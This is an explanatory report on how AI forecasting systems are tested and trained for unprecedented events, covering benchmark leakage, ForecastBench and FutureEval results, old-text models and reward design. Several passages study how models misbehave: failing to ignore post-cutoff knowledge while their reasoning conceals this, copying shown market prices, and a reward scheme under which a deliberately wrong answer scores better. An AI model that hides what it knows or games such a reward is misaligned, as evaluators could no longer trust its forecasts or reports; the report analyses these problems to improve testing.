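Questions generated from news articles have a similar bias. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecast would have been far below 1%, but the answer was yes because the question was written from an article about the body. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the collection containing this one are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. They trained a small language model from 2021 on the collection's four-option questions without giving it any news, and it chose the right answer up to 80% of the time, compared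 with 25% for guessing. Testing forecasters on such questions rewards them for overestimating the probability of unseen events. A forecaster who sensibly gave the Detroit event a probability of 0.01% would get a very poor log score of 9.2.

Searches can leak answers too. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the winner of that October's Nobel Peace Prize. Removing pages that reveal the outcome doesn't fully solve this, because the original version of a removed page may have contained misleading evidence that a real forecaster would have seen. The search software may also have learned from later text which old pages turned out to matter. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) therefore argues that a language model with an early cutoff protects a backtest only if the model that finds its documents also has an early cutoff.

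### Models that can't pretend not to know

Another approach is to tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. The models scored much better on events before their cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of that gap. It removed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for geopolitics. The researchers suspect that models find it harder to ignore widely reported events. Since the most surprising events get a lot of coverage, a backtest could greatly exaggerate how well a model would have foreseen them.

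Harder questions after the cutoff don't seem to explain the gap. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had training data from that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September, had 0.204. On questions after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. This is only one pair of models, but it fits the overall pattern. Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have revealed the problem, because over 98% of it didn't refer to later events.

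Better prompts help models ignore what happened after a pretend cutoff date, but not enough. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that the date was before certain historical events, then asked whether those events had ever occurred. It correctly answered no 72% of the time. This rose to about 90% when it first had to restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts from before that date. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered success rates on questions where the later event was relevant but not mentioned, with GPT-4o's falling from 51% to 25%.

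### What cleaner tests can show

| Test | What it can show | Main limit for unseen events |
|---|---|---|
| Live questions | Accuracy on real events whose outcomes nobody knows yet | Slow, with few rare events |
| Past questions after a strict cutoff | Accuracy on real events, with immediate results | A short period that may contain no major surprise |
| Anonymised histories | How well a model reads a pattern without recalling what followed | Takes away knowledge that a forecaster should use |
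| Simulated worlds | Accuracy against a known probability | May not carry over to the real world |
| Models trained only on old text | Reactions to decades of real surprises | Weak models and imperfectly dated text |

Live questions are the best protection against leaked outcomes, but a model with search can still copy the current prediction market price. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the market price and measuring how much they improve on it.

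A strict cutoff has to apply to each model separately. *WorldReasoner* (2026) excludes a question for any model whose training data extend past the question's start date. Without this filter, models with recent cutoffs looked much better than they were. To address leaks through search, *Hindcast* (2026) gives models only monthly Reddit archives, which don't change after publication. A question that is safe for this year's models may still be in the training data of next year's, so the test is designed to be rerun with newer questions.

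Anonymised histories are real data with the names and dates removed, such as the unlabelled COVID-19 series that Merrill and colleagues used. They can't be used to test how well a model applies information about a disease, because the disease isn't named. Restoring the names would allow that test, but the model could then also reproduce what its training data contained about the pandemic.

Simulations can avoid the sample-size problem. A researcher can restart a simulation from the same position 10,000 times, with different random events each time. If the event happens in 100 of the runs, its true chance is 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. The researcher can then compare a single forecast with that figure, without collecting hundreds of forecasts and waiting for one of the events to happen.

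### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before a certain date can be tested on real events after that date, because its training data doesn't include the outcomes. Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, proposed training a model on text up to 2019 and testing its forecasts up to 2024, a period that includes the pandemic. Two research groups used much earlier cutoffs. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on text from 1700 to 1913.

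Both groups measured the models' surprisal on short descriptions of historical events, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the text, divided by the text's length. Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprisal rose for events after its training cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia, dated 1700 to 2025. Surprisal began to rise around the cutoff for the historical models but stayed flat for a modern Llama model.

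This isn't yet evidence about forecasting, because neither test asked the models for the probability of an event. A description of a moon landing may also be surprising only because of its vocabulary. Luo and colleagues found signs that wording matters on a separate test of everyday reasoning, where rewriting the questions in old-fashioned prose raised TypewriterLM's accuracy from 36% to 40% and lowered that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, from 66% to 54%. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, gives another reason for caution. Surprise at later events also rose in models of older text without that cutoff, including one whose training data contained the history used in the test.

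Old text is also hard to date. Levine and colleagues report that talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, despite their filters. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a long-running publication that the library catalogue dated by its first year. In their recall test, the best version of TypewriterLM correctly described and dated only 0.1% of events after its cutoff, but also only 6.2% of earlier events. Its training text may therefore have covered many later events that it couldn't recall.

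Models with more recent cutoffs allow a more direct test. *DatedGPT* (2026) used news headlines to predict share returns and compared models that had seen text from later years with models that had not. In one model family, this hindsight raised the average return of the resulting portfolios from 0.283% to 0.330%. Share prices move every day, so the result shows the benefit of hindsight for familiar events. The benefit could be much greater for a rare event such as a pandemic.

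Researchers could test forecasts of unseen events by asking a model trained only on text from before a cutoff date for the probabilities of later events that happened and of similar ones that didn't. The questions would use only words that were common before the cutoff. Researchers would still have only one course of history to compare the answers with. A world war changes the outcome of thousands of questions at once, so even a century of events may contain only a few independent surprises of that size.

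## What forecasting benchmarks show about novel questions

As of late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems score about as well as top human forecasters on public tests. Alexander wrote in November that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. But most of these questions seem to be about new instances of familiar kinds of event, so a system could match top human forecasters on them and still be bad at estimating the probability of something that has never happened.

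### ForecastBench and the July 2026 result

Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench to compare AI forecasters on a standard set of questions about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it. Each round has 500 questions, split evenly between two kinds.

A program generates *dataset questions* by filling in templates from public data on armed conflicts, the economy, share prices, the weather and Wikipedia. A question might ask whether a share price will be higher on a given date. Forecasters can look up the series and calculate a base rate. *Market questions* come from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes these as often requiring "judgment about novel, one-off events", which in some ways makes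 them a better test of human-like skill.

| | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for a forecaster | Base rate from the data series | Market price, shown with the question |
| AI first matched or passed superforecasters | May 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
| Standing in July 2026 | 17 AI entries above the superforecasters, on a preliminary ranking | Cassi AI's system and one anonymous entry above the superforecasters' median forecast |

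On both kinds of question together, the institute could not distinguish the best systems' accuracy from the superforecasters'. If Cassi AI's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is 14 to 16%. These figures don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, because having too few questions can also produce them.

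A one-off event, such as a presidential election, can still have precedents. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complains that two of the institute's own examples of market questions are dataset questions "in market clothing". One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and the other was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster could start on either with a table of past results. Market questions therefore aren't always novel, though two examples can't show what the rest are like.

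### A human baseline from 2024

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed analysis of ForecastBench's published data, reports that the superforecasters' scores come from a single set of forecasts, made by 39 people on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. AI entries had by then answered up to 3,076 market questions from later rounds, none of which the superforecasters had seen.

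The institute adjusts for difficulty to compare scores on different questions. It subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's own on each market question, then converts the average to an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. In August the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi AI's system scored 76.6.

Scores on this index can't be compared across months. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because the average question in the pool had become harder for the market to predict. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* correctly reported in April that superforecasters led the nearest AI entry on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, but that lead has since disappeared.

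Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. It cites research in which teams consistently beat individuals. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, because a team working normally might have done better than the group of individuals the AI systems matched.

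Some superforecasters had doubts about the test before the July result. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one notes that the benchmark tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human score by chance. This is a good reason to distrust a narrow lead by a single system. It is a weaker explanation for 17 entries scoring above the superforecasters on dataset questions, though some of those entries come from the same developers.

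The institute itself warns that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that rankings may shift as more answers come in, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for a range of values instead of one probability. No results from that round seem to have appeared by early December.

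A set of 57 market questions is too small to be a good test of rare events, even with a perfect adjustment for difficulty. If the events are independent and each has a 1% chance, it takes about 300 questions to be fairly sure of seeing at least one happen.

### What is left after the market price

ForecastBench gives both models and human forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. One superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The model may have copied the prices, though two good forecasters would also agree closely on easy questions.

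Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed price unchanged would score 70.9 on the index. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher. The superforecasters beat it by 4.7 points and Cassi AI's system by 5.7.

A stricter test covered 527 forecasters that had each answered at least 50 market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters looked significantly better, but chance alone would produce about two such results. Dominus bases this figure on an estimate that about 90 of the 527 might be exactly as good as the market.

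Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi AI's system should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's point of comparison. It is less convincing for Cassi AI's system, which the institute singled out because it was already at the top of the same leaderboard.

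Dominus writes that 442 forecasters scored worse than "the price they were handed", but the stricter test compares them with the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. So some forecasters may still have improved on the price they saw.

Unseen events often have no market to consult, so the more useful comparison is between forecasts made with and without a market price. ForecastBench ran its own baseline models both ways on the same questions. Their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than answering 50% every time. A good score on market questions can therefore come almost entirely from the market price. The baseline models lacked the tools and extra processing of the leading systems, so this result doesn't show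 how well Cassi AI's system would do without a price.

Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and less well when it was within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, as it was for about half of the questions. This is not good evidence that AI systems are worse at judging unlikely events, because a forecaster has little room to beat the market on them and much more room to lose. If the price is 2% and the event doesn't happen, the market's Brier score is 0.0004, so nobody can beat it by more than that, but a forecaster who said 20% would lose by 0.0396.

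### Can anyone improve on the market?

Good Judgment describes a test by the *Financial Times* of an AI system on American interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at one point below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, and Good Judgment treats this as a success for human judgment. But we can't tell from one correct forecast of 100% whether the forecasters were skilled or overconfident, and the same habit of claiming certainty would be disastrous with a rare event.

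Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores over 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, with Alaska still undecided. The comparison included no AI system. The superforecasters gave the Democrats a better chance than Polymarket did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all three. A single national swing could explain those three results, so the races are much weaker evidence than 16 independent ones would be. Interest-rate decisions and Senate elections have long histories, so neither test involved an unprecedented event.

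### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus' *FutureEval* avoids two of the problems with ForecastBench. Its Pro Forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, make new forecasts each season, and the bots answer the same questions without seeing the Pros' forecasts.

The main comparison is between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

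100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / professionals' probability of what happened).

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.0, which means the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −1.25 for spring 2026. The uncertainty range was −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could really have been better.

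The gap was even smaller in summer, when the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap of at least that size 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots also held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup in late August 2026, competing against the site's human users. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

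The spring tournament had 297 scored questions, of which the professionals answered 99. The questions covered a wide range of subjects, but all had answers within a few months. They included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, what the average American petrol price would be in April, and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. OpenAI hadn't filed before, but many other companies had, so the OpenAI question has a large reference class.

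The published example closest to an unprecedented event is a Metaculus question on whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026. The answer was yes. How novel the question was depends on when Metaculus asked it. Before any such designation, a forecaster would have found few comparable cases. Once the designation was in force, the forecaster only had to estimate whether it would last until May.

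On the professionals' 99 questions, the bots did worse on yes-or-no (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0), but better on numerical ones (+3.5). The samples are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions. Metaculus also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the range set for the question, so bots aren't penalised for their worst numerical forecasts. If a bot extrapolated a growth curve to an absurd value, as models did in the tests of simulated epidemics, the rejection could hide the error.

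The score is logarithmic, so one unlikely event can decide a season's result. Suppose the professionals give an event a 3% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens. The bots lose 110 points on that question, which lowers their average over 99 questions by 1.1 points, nearly as much as the spring gap. If the event doesn't happen, the bots gain only 2 points, or 0.02 on average. A season without such a surprise gives little information about which team handles rare events better.

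Metaculus tells its own bots, in their prompt, that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This advice is sensible when about two-thirds of yes-or-no questions resolve to no, as they did in spring. But a bot could score well by following it without being able to tell which unprecedented events were becoming more likely.

### Results by topic and training cutoff

If a model relies on its memory of similar events, its forecasts should get worse when the topic is unfamiliar or the events come after its cutoff. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* tested this on 3,000 Polymarket questions in nine categories. The models received only the question, with no market price, news or search. Half the questions were settled by the end of 2024 and half after 30 June 2025. The models were four versions of Claude, from 4.1 to 4.6, and two versions of Qwen2.5, all since superseded.

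On the later questions, the Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" for every question scored about 0.216. The larger Qwen model was no better than that, and the smaller one was worse. The Claude models' advantage was small, and newer versions of Claude did not improve on older ones. A base-rate score of 0.216 means that about a third of the questions went the less common way, so they weren't about rare events.

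Scores varied more by category than between versions of Claude. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on geopolitics and 0.129 on weather. Only 34 of the later questions were on geopolitics, too few to show that either model is better at them. The two results don't support the idea that political questions are always the hardest for AI.

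The study compares earlier events with later ones it calls "post-cutoff", but it lists training cutoffs after 30 June 2025 for three of the four Claude models, including one as late as January 2026. Some of the later events could therefore have been in the training data. All four models scored slightly better on the later events, so the test found no general loss of accuracy on newer events, but it can't rule one out.

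Two detailed results are closer to what we would expect if novelty matters. On the earlier questions, the Claude models did at least as well on heavily traded markets as on thinly traded ones, but on the later questions they did worse on the heavily traded ones. Memory may have helped with prominent events that the models had read about. The average correlation between two models' errors also rose from 0.42 to 0.62. If that holds for unseen events in general, averaging several models' answers will remove less of the error than it does on familiar questions.

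The same study cites KalshiBench, a 2025 test on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The leading models were systematically overconfident, and most scored worse than they would have by always predicting the base rate. This is a reason to be cautious about asking a model for a probability alone. However, the test doesn't separate unprecedented events from other questions, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

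### When news makes a forecast worse

Searching for recent news seems the obvious remedy when a model's training data contain nothing about an event. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now superseded, on 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, 25 in each of six categories. The models answered each question once without news and once with up to ten excerpts from articles published before the question was written.

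| Category | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sport | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

These figures are averages over the four models. News raised GPT-5's overall accuracy from 63% to 66% and lowered the other three models' accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. Each category has only 25 questions, so even the larger changes come from a few answers per model.

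The study also gives Brier scores, but some of them can't be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, and its reported Brier score was 0.40. If it gave each answer it chose a probability of at least 50%, each correct answer would score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could be at most 0.34. In the study's examples, the number after a "no" sometimes seems to be the probability of "yes" and sometimes the model's confidence in "no", which may explain the error. The percentages of correct answers don't depend on that number.

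One of the errors, on a question about whether American tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June, is especially relevant to unseen events. Without news, a model answered no, citing precedent and the difficulty of changing policy. It switched to yes after reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, and was wrong. Before an unprecedented event, news about it can only be speculation, preparation or warning. The headlines don't show how often such news is followed by the event it describes, so a forecaster has to estimate that separately.

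In another case, news articles led the model to misread the question. It was asked whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered about that instead. This error is particularly likely with new events and organisations, because most of the search results may be about something older with the same name.

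### Where weaker models still help

A model can be less accurate than the market and still improve on it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. They adjusted the existing forecast towards the language model's:

combined forecast = existing forecast + λ × (model's forecast − existing forecast).

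If the market gives an interest-rate cut 70%, the model gives it 55% and λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. Past questions determine λ. Let d be the model's forecast minus the existing one, and e the existing forecast minus the outcome. The value that gives the best Brier score is then

λ = −(average of d × e) / (average of d²).

λ is positive if the model's forecasts tended to be lower than the market's when the market was too high, and higher when it was too low. A model that often disagrees with the market, but in ways unrelated to the market's errors, gets a λ near zero.

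After calibration, the best single model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Combining the forecasts still improved the score by 3.35% (uncertainty range 1.8 to 4.9%). The models were from the gpt-oss and Llama 3 families, which have since been superseded, and ran without search access. The improvement was roughly half as large when the model was shown the existing forecast before giving its own, which is a good reason to ask for its estimate first.

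The models contributed larger corrections in markets with little trading and in small crowds. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that larger groups may already have used most of the information that a model could add. This is mildly encouraging for unseen events, which may attract few forecasters. But markets with little trading also include many ordinary questions that attract little interest. The method also needs plenty of similar past questions to estimate λ, and an event of an entirely new kind has none.

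### No label for the unprecedented

None of these tests labels its questions as unprecedented. ForecastBench sorts them by source, and FutureEval by subject and form of answer. The other studies use topic, date or the number of participants. These groupings may be related to novelty, but they don't measure it. For example, an election is political and heavily traded and has many precedents, while a new kind of equipment failure may be thinly traded and have none.

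An AI system can match superforecasters overall and still be much worse on novel questions. If 5% of a benchmark's questions are about unprecedented events, and the system's Brier score on those is 0.05 worse than the superforecasters', its average worsens by only 0.0025. It can offset that by being very slightly better on everything else. The uncertainty range for Cassi AI's score on market questions is about 0.035 wide, roughly 14 times that difference, so the published results couldn't reveal either a weakness or an advantage of this size on novel questions.

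Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are changing. Human forecasters also learn only from the past, so his argument doesn't show whether people or machines will do better. The test results don't show this either, because none of the tests included a separate comparison of the two on unprecedented questions.

Some evidence suggests that success on ordinary questions doesn't carry over to every other kind. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on these. Many conditions describe situations that have never arisen, which makes such questions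 closer to forecasts of unseen events. Top forecasters' repeated underestimates of AI progress are further evidence that success on ordinary questions doesn't always carry over.

A benchmark could add the missing label by recording, when it publishes each question, how many times the event had already happened, how many opportunities there had been, and which reference class was used. For the question about Anthropic, the entry would depend on whether the designation had already been made. Researchers could then score the questions with zero past occurrences separately, and compare each system with a simple zero-count estimate as well as with the market.

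The larger question pools might be just big enough to give a rough result for unprecedented events. If 5% of the 3,076 market questions that some AI entries answered were unprecedented, there would be about 154 of them. If those events had an average probability of 10%, about 15 would happen, enough to detect a large error in the average forecast if the events were independent. If the average were 1%, only one or two would happen. At the same 5% rate, the superforecasters' 57 questions would include about three unprecedented ones, far too few to compare the superforecasters' accuracy with anyone else's.

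## Training a model to leave room for the unprecedented

Developers can also train a model to forecast by rewarding it for good probabilities on questions whose outcomes are already known. Several groups have improved forecasts of ordinary events this way. It is harder to know whether such training helps with unprecedented events, because very few of the training questions involve one that went on to happen.

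### How the training works

The method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes its better attempts more likely. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, use it on yes-or-no questions from the news:

1. Choose a past date and a question that was settled later. One example, dated 3 December 2025, asks whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire before March 2026.
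2. Give the model the question and summaries of news from before that date.
3. Have the model write eight separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability.
4. Score each probability against the outcome.
5. Subtract the average of the eight scores from each one, then adjust the model so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

The score has to be *proper*, meaning forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier and log scores are both proper. The reasoning gets no separate score.

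Suppose a model gives four answers to a question about a rare event, and the reward is the negative Brier score, so that higher is better.

| Forecast | Reward minus average if the event doesn't happen | If it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.013 | −0.147 |
| 5% | +0.011 | −0.069 |
| 10% | +0.003 | +0.023 |
| 20% | −0.027 | +0.193 |

If the true chance is 1%, about 99 in 100 such questions push the model slightly towards 1%, and one pushes it hard towards 20%. On average, the small pushes outweigh the large one, but in a small set of questions the event may happen in none of them, or in three. If all the model's attempts at a question give the same probability, it learns nothing from that question.

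*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) tested how much this luck matters. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and replaced each answer with a random draw, so that an answer of 40 became 100 with 40% probability and 0 otherwise. In one run, a small model trained on the draws performed more like a model trained on the true answers. In another run, with different draws, it performed more like one that had learned only the answer format.

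Levy therefore used market prices instead of outcomes as the training target. This is an advantage for rare events, because the model can learn from one question priced at 1% what it would otherwise need hundreds of outcomes to learn. But the model also learns the market's mistakes, and many unseen events have no market. Levy's trained model gave probabilities closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but that doesn't show it forecast the outcomes better.

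### A routine step that drives forecasts to zero

The most common algorithm for this training, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), normally also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this division can change the probability the model is trained to give.

Their formula gives a striking result for rare events. Suppose the reward is the Brier score and a model's attempts all lie close to some probability p. If the event doesn't happen, the spread of the rewards is proportional to p, and if it does, to 1 − p. When p is small, dividing by the spread greatly magnifies the lesson from every non-occurrence. The model then learns as if the odds of the event were

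true odds × odds of the current forecast.

If the true chance is 1% and the model correctly forecasts 1%, both odds are 1/99, so the training target is their product, odds of 1/9,801, or a probability of about 0.01%. As the forecast falls, the target falls too, until the forecast is near zero. The same happens to the forecast for any event with a true chance below 50%.

This would explain the forecasts of exactly zero in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39.3% of that model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Ye and colleagues found that the division worsened a model's probabilities but hardly changed how often its favoured answer was right, so a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the problem. The forecasting projects described next all leave the division out of their main models.

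### OpenForecaster and its questions

Yes-or-no questions give a noisy training signal because a model can guess the right answer despite bad reasoning. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025) instead trained a model, OpenForecaster, on open-ended questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gives one answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

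The training questions came from about 248,000 news articles from five outlets. One language model wrote three questions about each article, and another rejected questions that the article didn't clearly answer, kept the best one per article and removed hints. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer itself. After further filtering, 52,183 of the original 745,000 questions remained. The filtering was necessary because training on questions that still revealed their answers made the model worse at forecasting.

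If the model gives its answer a probability q, the reward is

1 + 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

The first 1 rewards accuracy, and the rest is a version of the Brier score. At 30% confidence, a right answer scores 1.51 and a wrong one scores −0.09.

OpenForecaster has 8 billion parameters, but on 302 later questions it had a better Brier-type score than OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times as large. Its calibration also improved on tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, and the exam-style GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

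The effect on consistency was less clear. The main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of whether forecasts obey the rules of probability, but the detailed results give 15% and 4%. In the detailed results, the model also got worse at giving an event and its negation probabilities that add up to 100%, with violations rising by 46% on one measure and 37% on the other. That is a bad sign for unlikely events, because a small error in the total can be many times the event's own probability.

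### Results from other trained forecasters

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 generated by software. On 1,265 later questions, seven combined runs had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market price. The developers showed the model each question only once, because on a second pass it started to memorise outcomes.

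Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a forecaster that looks better suited to unseen events. Mantic, which develops AI forecasting systems, trained it with Thinking Machines' software service. The model lists scenarios that could lead to the event and gives each one a weight and a range of dates. A program then calculates the chance that the event happens before the deadline, so a longer deadline can never get a lower probability. Training on about 10,000 questions raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. On this scale, always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without the scenario tools and prepared research, the gain was about 3 points instead of 7.

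However, the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. The model could have learned some of the test outcomes from news summaries in the later training questions.

In *AlphaBet*, the model searches for its own evidence and forecasts each event on several dates. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events. On later events, its Brier score for questions with several possible answers fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on one date per event lowered it only to 0.668. Training on several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

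They also gave different models the same sets of articles to separate the effect of better searching from that of better judgement. Using the articles the trained model had found improved scores by 0.011 to 0.016. With identical articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the original, and with no articles it still scored 0.035 better. Most of the gain therefore came from better judgement in turning evidence into probabilities, which a forecaster also needs when a search finds no precedent.

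### Brier or log reward

The choice of score matters more for rare events than for common ones. The table compares the differences in reward that a model would learn from.

| Comparison | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Event doesn't happen: gain from saying 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| Event happens: loss from saying 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.018 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary event doesn't happen: gain from saying 50% instead of 60% | 0.11 | 0.22 |

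Under the Brier score, one ordinary question affects training as much as about 1,100 questions about a rare event that doesn't happen. Even when the rare event happens, the difference between predicting 0.1% and 1% affects training less than the ordinary question does. Training on this score therefore does very little to correct a model's small probabilities.

The log score gives a much stronger training signal, but a single occurrence outweighs about 250 questions where the event didn't happen and ten ordinary ones. The model's small probabilities then depend on which few surprises are in the training set, and one wrong entry in the answer key shifts them as much as a real surprise does. Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score, possibly because that score is bounded.

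Turtel and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with each of five proper scoring rules as the reward, using the same 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions. The average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies was 11.0 percentage points before training, 5.7 after training with the Brier score and 4.3 after training with the log score. These two trained models had nearly identical Brier scores of about 0.165. Most of the rewards had only one training run each, so small differences may be due to chance.

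This comparison provides little evidence about rare events, because 27% of the training questions resolved yes. The researchers also treated every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1% to keep the log score finite, so the model couldn't improve its score by distinguishing one in a thousand from one in a million.

Another of the five rewards, called Beta(2,8), puts more weight on low probabilities, but not on very low ones. Its weight peaks at 12.5% and falls to zero at 0%. Below about 3.6%, it pushes the model less than the Brier score does. Someone who wants a reward for one-in-a-thousand events should check the weight at 0.1%, because a reward described as emphasizing low probabilities may emphasize those around 10%.

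### Rewarding confidence alongside the answer

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) also had the model state its confidence, and subtracted from the reward the squared difference between that confidence and the 1 or 0 its answer had earned.

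If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so choosing a worse answer can't increase the average reward. With a log score in the same formula, it could. An answer with an even chance of being right would receive 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive zero. Yes-or-no forecasts don't have this problem, because the model can't choose what happens.

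Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on those and on six unfamiliar sets of questions.

| Model | Calibration error, familiar task | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
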